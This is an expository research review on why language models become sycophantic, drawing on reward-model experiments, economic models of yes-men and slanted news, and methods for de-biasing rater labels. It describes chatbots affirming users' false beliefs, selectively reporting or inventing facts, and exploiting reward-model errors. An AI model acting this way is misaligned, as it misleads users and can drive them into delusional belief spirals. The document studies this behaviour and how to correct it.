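The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested had a positive gap on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The questions came from standard tests of factual knowledge, such as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Positive gaps were slightly more common when the user instead challenged an answer the assistant had already given. The three reward models differed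 in size but had positive gaps about equally often.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model, this time without telling it to agree or to correct. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap.

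This is good evidence that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. But the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers, so we should expect some agreement between the two. The gap was also negative on most prompts, where choosing the highest-scoring answer made the model more truthful.

The researchers also compared the language model with a version trained with full reinforcement learning using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the prompt set as a whole. This fits the theory less directly than the best-of-N result does, because most prompts had negative gaps. Either sycophancy must have risen more on the other prompts than it fell on these, or the reward used to train the PPO version must have favoured agreement more than the reward used in the test.

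### How closely real training follows the formula

The theorems assume that developers have unlimited labels and that training finds the exact optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the weak-pressure rule in real training runs. They changed how much reward a reward model gave for features such as headings and lists. Before training, they used each feature's covariance with the change in reward to forecast how a small language model would respond.

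They ran the test from six starting policies and left out two of the eight altered reward models because those two had made answers grow out of control. The forecasts agreed across starting policies on the direction of 20 changes, and were right about all 20. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. Another forecast, based on how much the score fell when the researchers deleted a feature from an answer, explained only 50%. It missed most of the change in length, which had risen because longer answers tended to contain the rewarded features. Agreement could increase in the same way if it tends to accompany something else that raters like.

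However, the policy moved less than the exact solution predicts. In the notation used here, the penalty corresponded to a β of 200, with rewards measured in standard deviations, but after 200 training steps the policy had moved only as far as the weak-pressure formula predicts for a β of 41 to 49. The initial speed of change did not depend on β, so in a short run the number of steps matters more than the penalty.

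A forecast also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the covariances change too. Wang and colleagues forecast how each edit would affect the difference between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. The forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly early in training (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by the end the order had largely reversed (−0.77). When they instead replaced the reward model with a better-trained one, the order held. None of these experiments measured agreement with users, so they support the general rule but don't show how strongly it affects sycophancy.

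### How much preference training adds

If optimization amplifies sycophancy, models should become more sycophantic during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested this on three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores just before preference training were at least 92% of their scores just after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

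These results show that much of the sycophancy was already in the base policy, which the theorems take as given. This sometimes left little room for amplification. SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, so p × (1 − p) averaged at most 0.08, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split policy. Yang and colleagues add that other AI models wrote much of the earlier training data. Those models had gone through preference training, so raters' preferences may have entered the base policy through that data.

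*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a second study of OLMo 3, found a much larger effect. The share of correct answers the model gave up when a user objected rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on a similar test, but starting from about 60%. They used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections, while the second study used multiple-choice questions and a single objection.

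The study with the larger effect also tested the effect of the labels. In half of the preference data, a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers. A model trained on this half alone gave up 35% of its correct answers, while one trained with the labels swapped gave up only 0.6%. Few of the labels concerned agreement, but the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. The training therefore probably rewarded resembling the large model in general, including in this respect. Optimization can thus increase sycophancy even if no rater holds a false belief.

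Yao and colleagues help explain why such studies disagree. They found that models which had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But those models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, while every model with further training gave way more often. In the Tülu 3 family, this increase appeared before preference training, which then reduced it. The amount of sycophancy researchers attribute to preference training therefore depends on which behaviour they measure and in which model.

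### Reward over-optimization

Reward over-optimization occurs when pushing a policy further towards a learned reward stops improving what developers want, or makes it worse. In the classic experiment, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its true reward, as measured by the fixed model, first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from that point, then fell.

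Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the effect of the number of labels. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

This rule fitted their experiments closely for best-of-N and for a method that reweights answers by their reward. It implies that developers should let the policy move away from the base policy only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels they collect. Beyond that limit, the policy mostly exploits errors in the reward model.

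The goldfish error differs from these because the reward model has learned the raters' preferences correctly. In experiments of this kind, the raters' preferences define the true reward, so a model that affirms the myth more often would count as improved. More labels would only justify a larger KL budget. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels slows over-optimization, with diminishing benefits. However, this retraining would not remove an error that the raters share.

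A sensible KL budget would not prevent the amplification either. Moving from an even split to complete certainty on the goldfish question requires a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each prompt, which supports a budget of about log 300, or 5.7. A developer could therefore stay well within that budget and still train a model that almost always affirms the myth.

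## What happens when the answer-giver knows the judge's belief

Training on biased labels can produce a chatbot that agrees with its judges without anyone planning it. People sometimes agree with a judge on purpose, when they know what the judge believes and depend on the judge's approval. Economists modelled this behaviour decades before chatbots. In most of their models, the judge understands that people have a reason to flatter, which limits how far the flattery can go.

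### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's opinion of their work. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A manager needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and has a rough estimate of it. A worker can produce a better estimate by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can only reward the worker for coming close to the manager's own estimate.

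This arrangement works only if the worker can't find out what the manager thinks. The worker's best guess at the manager's estimate is then their own best estimate of the number, and working harder brings their estimate closer to the manager's.

Suppose a worker must report how many weeks a project will take. The worker's analysis gives 20 weeks, with a standard deviation of 3, and the manager's private estimate has a standard deviation of 4. The worker also has a hint, with a standard deviation of 5, that the manager expects 12 weeks. As a predictor of the manager's estimate, the worker's analysis has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, the same as the hint. The worker should therefore weight the two equally, and earns the most by reporting 16 weeks, halfway between them.

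Part of this adjustment is reasonable, because the manager's opinion is also evidence about the project. But it is weak evidence, and a worker who only wanted to be right would report 18.6 weeks. The other 2.6 weeks of the adjustment are there to please the manager.

A manager who understands this can partly correct for it. They can double the report and subtract their own estimate to recover the worker's finding, but the result also includes the error in the hint, which raises the standard deviation from 3 weeks to 5.8. If the worker knows the manager's estimate exactly, the worker repeats it and the manager learns nothing. A chatbot user who states an opinion in the prompt also leaves the chatbot in no doubt about what they believe.

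Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms have to choose between incentive pay and honesty, and design contracts under which a worker both makes the effort and tells the truth. A post on Overcoming Bias objects that in the model, managers should hide their opinions until the last possible moment, yet real managers with yes-men usually make their opinions very clear. The post suggests that these managers are signalling dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

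### A newspaper that slants its reports

Gentzkow and Shapiro study a firm that wants a reputation for accuracy. As explained earlier, readers think better of a firm whose reports fit their beliefs, but the calculation behind that result assumed that ordinary firms report honestly. A firm that knows how its readers think will be tempted to misreport a finding that contradicts their beliefs.

In the earlier example, the reader is 70% sure of R and an ordinary firm's findings are right 80% of the time. If the truth never comes out, reporting R improves a firm's reputation, because the reader expects a high-quality firm to report R 70% of the time and an honest ordinary firm to report it only 62% of the time. But if ordinary firms always reported R, reporting the opposite would prove that a firm was high-quality, because only high-quality firms would do so.

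The ordinary firm ends up between these extremes, at the point where both reports earn it the same trust. For that, it has to report R exactly as often as a high-quality firm would. It passes on all its findings in favour of R, and misreports a share σ of the other 38%:

0.62 + 0.38σ = 0.70

This gives σ = 0.21, so the firm misreports about 21% of its unwelcome findings. For any prior θ and accuracy π, the share is

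σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

If the reader were only 60% sure of R, the firm would misreport 9%. If the reader were 70% sure but the firm's findings were right 95% of the time, it would misreport 6%. (Without any chance of the truth emerging, other outcomes are possible too, but even a tiny chance leaves only one, which is close to this.)

The next table shows how a reader's trust, starting at 50%, would change if ordinary firms slanted more or less than this and readers knew it.

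| Unwelcome findings misreported | Trust after a report of R | Trust after the opposite report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 44% |
| 21% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 46% | 61% |
| 90% | 42% | 89% |

At 21% the firm gains no trust by slanting, because readers already allow for it. Its reports are right only 78% of the time, compared with 80% if it were honest. Readers would pay more for honest reports, so both sides lose. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that when high-quality firms are rare, a rule forcing the firm to be honest would leave the firm better off and its readers no worse off. A promise to be honest wouldn't work, because if readers believed it, the firm would again gain trust by slanting.

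### What checking does to the slant

A firm has less reason to slant its report if readers may learn the truth, because a report exposed as false proves that the firm isn't high quality. If readers always learn the truth, the firm does best to report the more likely state, which is the one its finding favours.

The firm can have reason to be honest even if the truth might not come out. Suppose its future profit is proportional to its readers' trust, which starts at 50%, and the firm shares their prior. If readers expect honesty, a firm that misreports an unwelcome finding gains 9 percentage points of trust when the truth stays hidden and loses an average of 15 when it comes out. The firm should then be honest if the truth comes out at least 38% of the time.

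Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and a lot in coverage of foreign wars. They note that local sports columnists, whose predictions readers can soon check, don't excessively favour the local team. Rival newspapers can also expose a false report, but adding more papers to a market may not reduce the slant if one company owns them all. Similarly, asking the same chatbot a second time is probably a weak check on its first answer.

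It also matters which answers people check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) considers a company that wants its model to look as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. The model gives an estimate on a scale instead of choosing between two states, and this reverses the incentive to agree with the user. A reliable source puts more weight on its evidence and less on what everyone already thought, so its honest answers tend to be further from what the user expects. A less reliable model can imitate it by exaggerating that difference.

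For example, suppose the model should give its evidence 50% of the weight in its estimates, while a model as good as advertised would give its evidence 90%. By Cheng and Reshidi's formulas, if nobody checks the answers, the company does best to push each one 34% further from the user's prior than the model's honest estimate is. If users check every answer, the company does best to push each one about 7% further.

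Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones by a large enough margin. A check tends to hurt the less reliable model, so the company gains by keeping some answers close to what users expect, because users check those less often. Fatollahi defends extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence as a good use of a judge's time, but it can also reward sources for agreeing with the judge.

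However, a source can seek approval without pandering. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models AI tools that seek only a user's approval and finds that experts still tell the truth in equilibrium.

### A reward that never adjusts

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the advantage of agreeing shrinks as the firm slants more, and it disappears at 21%. A fixed reward model stays at the first row of the table. It was trained on labels for answers written before the policy had adapted to the reward, and throughout the policy's training it scores the goldfish myth 0.91 higher than the correction, however often the policy affirms the myth. The KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves.

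Developers could collect new labels from raters who know that the policy has learned to agree. This would help if raters had favoured agreement because they took it as a sign that the source was knowledgeable. But it would do little about the goldfish myth. A rater who gives the answer's author no credit for agreeing is still 80% sure that goldfish forget within three seconds, so the answer that affirms the myth still looks more likely to be right.

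### What agreement is worth

Someone who hears a chatbot agree with them should become more confident only if the chatbot agrees more often when they are right than when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is

P(agrees | user is right) / P(agrees | user is wrong)

Suppose that before optimization a chatbot agrees with 80% of users' true beliefs and 20% of their false ones, a ratio of 4. Developers then optimize it against a reward that gives agreement a bonus of 0.91, whether or not the user is right. The last column shows how confident a user should be after the chatbot agrees with a belief they were 80% sure of.

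| β | Agrees if user is right | Agrees if user is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 94% |
| 1 | 91% | 38% | 2.4 | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 96% | 1.04 | 81% |

As optimization pressure grows, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, where agreement is no evidence that the user's belief is correct. A user who hasn't noticed the change will still raise their confidence to 94% each time the answer agrees with them.

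Disagreement becomes more informative over the same range. At β = 5, the chatbot is about 15 times as likely to contradict a user who is wrong as one who is right, so a user who is 80% confident in a belief should drop to 21% after being contradicted. Before optimization, the same user should have dropped only to 50%. But the chatbot now contradicts only 4% of false beliefs, so users will seldom benefit from this.

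The earlier argument for trusting a source that agrees with the judge was that the judge is usually right, so good sources agree more often. That argument fails for a source that agrees with everyone. The argument for relying on a calibrated prior still holds, because a user who was right to be 80% sure before asking is still right to be 80% sure afterwards.

### Rational users who spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examine what happens over a long conversation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Cases like that of Eugene Torres prompted their work. Torres, an accountant, came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. They report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

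In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The bot privately sees two facts, each of which favours the true claim with probability 60%. It then reports something about one of them, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. An impartial bot picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot says whatever best supports the claim the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The bot's sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which it responds sycophantically. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% for several leading models.

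The first kind of user assumes that the bot is impartial, and multiplies a claim's odds by 1.5 after each report in its favour. Twelve more reports for the claim than against it raise the user's confidence from 50% to above 99%. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate, and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It was significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and happened in half of the conversations at 100%. A bot that made up facts at random caused fewer spirals at every rate, so the sycophantic bot's agreement added to the harm done by false information.

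The count includes users who later recover. At a sycophancy rate of 10%, about 54% of the reports a user gets will favour the truth, even if the user is nearly certain of the false claim. Above a rate of about 17%, most reports to such a user will favour the false claim, and a convinced user tends to stay convinced.

Forcing the bot to tell the truth helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the bot can still choose which fact to mention. If the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two facts will support it 64% of the time, so the bot can report a supporting fact that often, whereas an impartial bot would do so 40% of the time. If the bot always picks a fact that supports the user's claim when there is one, a user whose belief in the truth drops below about 29% will on average move further from the truth.

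Users in a second group know that the bot may be sycophantic. They start by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then estimate the actual rate as they go. They spiral much less often. Their risk is still significantly higher than with an impartial bot at rates from 10% to 50%, but it declines at higher rates because heavy sycophancy is easy to spot. A sycophantic bot that states only facts is more dangerous to these users than one that makes things up, probably because selected facts look more like what an impartial bot would say.

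The words "ideal Bayesians" in the title fit the second group better than the first, which does the arithmetic perfectly but starts from a false assumption about the bot. The second group's risk is limited. If a Bayesian starts undecided and has the right model of the bots, the odds they give to a false claim average 1 at every stage, so those odds can reach 99 to 1 in at most about one conversation in 99. This limit is an average over all the sycophancy rates they considered possible, and the risk from a particular bot can be somewhat higher. So the very high rates of spiralling come from trusting the bot too much, although a small risk remains even for someone who doesn't. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk matters with so many users, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

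Real users may also do worse than the second group. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling. Actual chatbots do more than select facts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in its participants' logs ascribed grand significance to the user, and that the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas.

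### Agreement as biased sampling

Batista and Griffiths describe the same problem as one of sampling. An honest source draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic source draws them from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates on the sycophantic source's examples as if they came from an honest one.

Let p(h) be the user's current belief in each hypothesis. The user states one of them, h*, with probability p(h*), and the source supplies an example d with probability p(d | h*). Averaging over what the user might say, the chance of seeing d is

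Σ p(d | h*) × p(h*) = p(d)

which is exactly how often the user already expected to see it. The average belief after the update is therefore the same as before, whatever the truth is. Suppose many users are each 80% sure of the goldfish myth and get one piece of evidence that is 70% reliable. Honest evidence would lower their average confidence in the myth to 71%, because the myth is false. Sycophantic evidence leaves it at 80%.

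The equation also explains why the bias is hard to notice. On their own, the examples look just as the user would expect from an honest source. The user could detect the bias only by noticing that the examples change when the user states a different opinion.

Individual users' beliefs change even though the average doesn't. If a user states the goldfish myth and the next ten pieces of evidence are all drawn as if the myth were true, about seven will support it, and the user's confidence will rise from 80% to 99%.

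Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task in which the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated their hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The first triple was always 2, 4, 6, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the others. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming version might offer 8, 10, 12 and the disconfirming one 2, 8, 14. Both versions were meant to offer only triples that fit the true rule.

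| How the chatbot chose examples | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples discovered the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

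Confirming and contradicting examples had very different effects on confidence, but the difference in discovery rates was not statistically significant. Surprisingly, random examples did much better than contradicting ones. The results are also harder to interpret because 16% of people in the random condition left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples, so its answers may not reflect a tendency to please users.

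### People who allow for the slant

If users expect a chatbot to side with them, they can discount what it says, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found signs of this in an experiment with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

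The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions were closer together after talking to it, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between them. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. When the chatbot was told to be more sycophantic, most of the convergence disappeared, but people did not end up significantly further apart than those who had no chat.

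Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people correct for the sycophancy they are used to and learn from the information that remains. Extra sycophancy then misleads them because they don't expect it. In support of this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed disagreement more among weekly AI users than among people who used AI less often.

The chats were short, and people had no settled view on many of the questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who spends weeks discussing a single idea. It also measured averages, and a chatbot could improve most people's decisions while making a few people's much worse. But it is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can still be informative. In the table on what agreement is worth, the chatbot at β = 1 agrees with 38% of false beliefs, but its agreement is still useful to a user who knows that.

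### Deference that a chatbot can justify

A chatbot may have good reason to treat a user's opinion as evidence, just as the worker in the project example had good reason to move from 20 weeks to 18.6. A chatbot that changes its answer after hearing that opinion therefore isn't necessarily sycophantic.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the reasonable part of a model's shift toward the user's opinion from the rest. They asked language models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was culturally acceptable. If a model's probability shifts more when the user makes the prediction than when the third party does, the difference can't be explained just by somebody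 holding that opinion. The table gives the changes in log-odds.

| Model | Third party holds the opinion | Extra change if the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

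GPT-4o mini treated the third party's opinion roughly as if it were right 58% of the time, and gave the user's only a little more weight. Most of its response to the user could therefore be ordinary updating. The larger Llama model barely responded to the third party's opinion, but the user's would have moved it from 50% to about 63%.

The third party is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that a prompt mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some of the change in the first column could also be sycophancy. On the other hand, users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so their opinions about it deserve extra weight. This second problem seems minor here, because users had no obvious advantage on the study's questions.

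Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers were coherent. They asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome did or didn't occur, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should conclude and compared this with its actual conclusion. The user's opinion generally made the error worse when a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, but usually reduced it by accident when the model had reacted too weakly, which can make a sycophantic answer look more rational than an independent one.

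Training the smallest Llama model on its own most coherent answers cut the extra effect of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model became more even-handed largely because it started deferring to third parties too.

Most of these models are small or old. *Pander Score* (2026) tested 18 models, including recent ones, and measured how much a model's stated confidence in a claim depends on the view implied by the prompt. In ordinary conversation, the leading models' scores ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. Every model went along with doubtful claims much more readily when the prompt was an instruction. Someone who has learned how far to discount one chatbot's agreement may therefore badly misjudge another's, or the same chatbot's when they give it a task instead of asking its opinion.

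## How the prior can be removed from labels or rewards

Developers could correct the labels or the reward before the bias reaches the chatbot, rather than leaving users to discount its agreement after training. Several ways to do this follow from the formal models, but each needs information that the labels don't contain.

### Subtracting the prior

Because prior and evidence add on the log-odds scale, anyone who knows a rater's confidence before and after a check can recover the evidence by subtraction:

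log(likelihood ratio) = log-odds after − log-odds before

Suppose the goldfish rater reports 80% confidence in the myth before the check and 63% afterwards. In log-odds, the change is 0.54 − 1.39 = −0.85, which is the weight of a check that is right 70% of the time and contradicts the myth. The same check would move a rater who started at 20% to 9.7%, which is also a change of −0.85. A developer could add up these changes across raters and then count the prior once, or not at all.

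Subtraction also removes the effect of a wish if the wish raises both reports by the same amount, as in Little's model. But it doesn't undo double counting. If a rater counts their belief twice, they report 87% after the adverse check. Subtraction then gives 1.93 − 1.39 = +0.54 in log-odds, so the check appears to support the myth.

Preference labels don't include confidence reports, but if raters choose in proportion to their posterior, a developer who knows their shared prior can subtract its log-odds from the learned reward gap. For the goldfish myth, this gives 0.91 − 1.39 = −0.48, which favours the correction. If the myth were true, it would give 1.53 − 1.39 = +0.14, which favours the affirming answer. The sign is right in both cases because calibrated raters with an 80% prior affirm true claims more than 80% of the time and false claims less than 80% of the time.

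The developer's estimate of the prior has to lie between 71% and 82%, or one of the two signs will be wrong. Careless raters can also cause an error. If they choose at random on one pair in ten, the gap for a true claim shrinks to 1.32, and subtracting 1.39 makes the claim look false.

The method fails for raters who always pick the likelier answer. With the same rate of slips, their labels produce a gap of 2.94 whether the claim is true or false, so subtracting the prior leaves about 1.6 either way. Subtracting a different number would not help, because the labels are identical in both cases.

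### Estimating raters' errors from their labels

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each rater errs when the true answers are unknown, as in the patient records it considers. Its model gives each rater a table, now usually called a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each recorded answer for each true answer.

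The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. It first uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be the true one:

P(true answer is k | labels) ∝ P(k) × the product, over raters, of P(rater's label | true answer is k)

It then treats these probabilities as if they were the truth, re-estimates every rater's error rates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), it beats majority voting when raters have different error patterns.

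The model assumes that raters err independently once we know the true answer, which fails when raters share a belief. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the key assumption and describes the model as a simplification that has still proved very useful.

Suppose all the raters hold the same beliefs with 80% confidence and choose in proportion to their posterior, and the two answers appear in random order. Any two raters then agree on 68% of pairs. If their errors were independent, that level of agreement would imply that each rater was right about 80% of the time, so the model would estimate roughly that accuracy. Their actual accuracy is 71%. Because the raters are equally accurate, the model chooses the same answers as a majority vote and makes the same errors on false claims.

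Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, put the raters' views into the model. They consider tasks in which one label is more flattering to a statement, such as "factual" rather than "opinion". A rater gives the flattering label with probability

exp(−a × [(1 − w)(s − c)² + w × z])

Here c is the rater's political position and s the statement's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. z is 0 if the flattering label is correct and 1 if it isn't. w (p in Gemalmaz and Yin) is the weight the rater gives to the truth rather than to their politics, and raising a makes everyone more reluctant to give the flattering label. With w at 0.5 and a at 2, a rater at one end of the scale calls an opinion from their own side factual 37% of the time, and calls a genuine fact from the other end factual equally often. An EM algorithm estimates all these quantities,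 including the correct labels.

In a test of the method, 110 crowdworkers sorted 12 statements about gun control into facts and opinions. Across all 12, the workers' politics did not correlate significantly with the direction of their mistakes (−0.09). On the three hardest statements, the correlation was −0.26 (p = 0.007), and workers tended to favour statements that matched their politics. This fits the basic model, in which people rely more on their beliefs when their checks are weak.

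The new method was almost always more accurate than seven others, including majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of workers. However, there were only 12 statements, so a single extra correct label raises accuracy by eight percentage points. In Gemalmaz and Yin's simulations, which used 25 workers and 100 tasks, the method had its largest advantage when workers were strongly biased and held widely differing views, but it did no better than the best alternative when most workers had similar views. These simulations favoured the method because the data came from its own model.

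The method therefore helps most when raters are biased in different directions. If nearly all of them grew up hearing the goldfish saying, their ratings will show too little disagreement for the method to use.

### What labels alone cannot settle

Suppose a developer collects a million labels, and 71% favour the answer affirming the goldfish myth. The myth may be false, and the raters may have started out 80% sure of it. But the same checks would also have produced 71% if the myth were true and the raters had started out only 66% sure. With more labels, the developer could measure the 71% more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

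*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves and wants to infer what the person values. The observer has to split the behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely.

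Preferring simple explanations doesn't help an observer infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just acts that way, and that they want to do exactly what they do. Any explanation that fits also has a reverse that fits and is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", such as which actions count as mistakes, that no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

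Their theorem is about values, whereas the goldfish question has a factual answer that people can investigate. But the same problem arises for someone who has only the labels. Even Dawid and Skene's model fits the labels equally well if we swap true and false throughout and assume that the raters are usually wrong. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) points out that when the EM method appeared, nobody knew under what conditions the labels determined the model's parameters. Later researchers found guarantees for special cases, but these still require the raters' errors to be independent.

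A developer can resolve this ambiguity with a few known answers. Suppose raters consider some other claims 80% likely to be true, and the developer has established which of them are. If raters affirm 82% of the true claims and 71% of the false ones, then their 71% affirmation rate for the goldfish myth suggests that it is false, as long as they can check it about as well as the other claims.

The known answers must themselves be free of the shared belief. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) treats each judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that all the judges share and an individual error, and allows the reference labels to contain some of that bias too. With at least two judges and two sets of reference labels, the method can estimate how much the bias has affected each set. But the algebra alone shows that a bias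 affecting judges and references equally would be "silently credited as quality". Both real panels tested in the paper violated the model's assumptions, so the method remains unproven in practice.

Methods that use a few human labels to correct many AI labels have the same limit, because they treat the human labels as the truth. If people choose the goldfish myth 71% of the time, a perfect correction would make the AI labels do the same. In simulations for *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026), between 100 and 400 human labels were enough to correct most panels of 20 AI judges with a shared bias. This worked even when the judges' ratings ran opposite to the human's, since reliably reversed ratings are still informative. The error rose to about twice the usual level when the judges were near-copies of each other and measured something unrelated to what the human valued. *ABC-Align* (Frankel,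 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction during training, but deliberately leaves in some of the AI labels' bias when removing it would add too much random error.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

A majority vote can miss the right answer even when some models give it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that no rule can recover the right answer without supervision, but the failure of majority voting doesn't establish this, because some rules use more information than the votes.

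Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule in 2017 for choosing an answer from a group's votes. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Suppose the goldfish raters know that people like them affirm such claims 82% of the time when the claims are true and 71% of the time when they are false. A rater whose check went against the myth still thinks it 63% likely to be true, and so predicts that 78% of the others will affirm it (0.63 × 82% + 0.37 × 71%). A rater whose check supported the myth predicts 81%.

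| | Raters who choose the myth | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myth false | 71% | 79% | Correction |
| Myth true | 82% | 80% | Myth |

The rule gives the right answer in both cases, even though most raters choose the myth. The developer doesn't need to know the prior, because the raters' predictions supply the comparison. The rule also assumes that raters understand how others would vote if the claim were true and if it were false.

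The margins are small, however. If the myth were true, it would take about 1,600 independent labels for the two-point difference to reach twice its standard error. The rule also fails when raters always pick the likelier answer, because they all choose the myth and correctly predict that everyone else will, so no answer is chosen more often than predicted.

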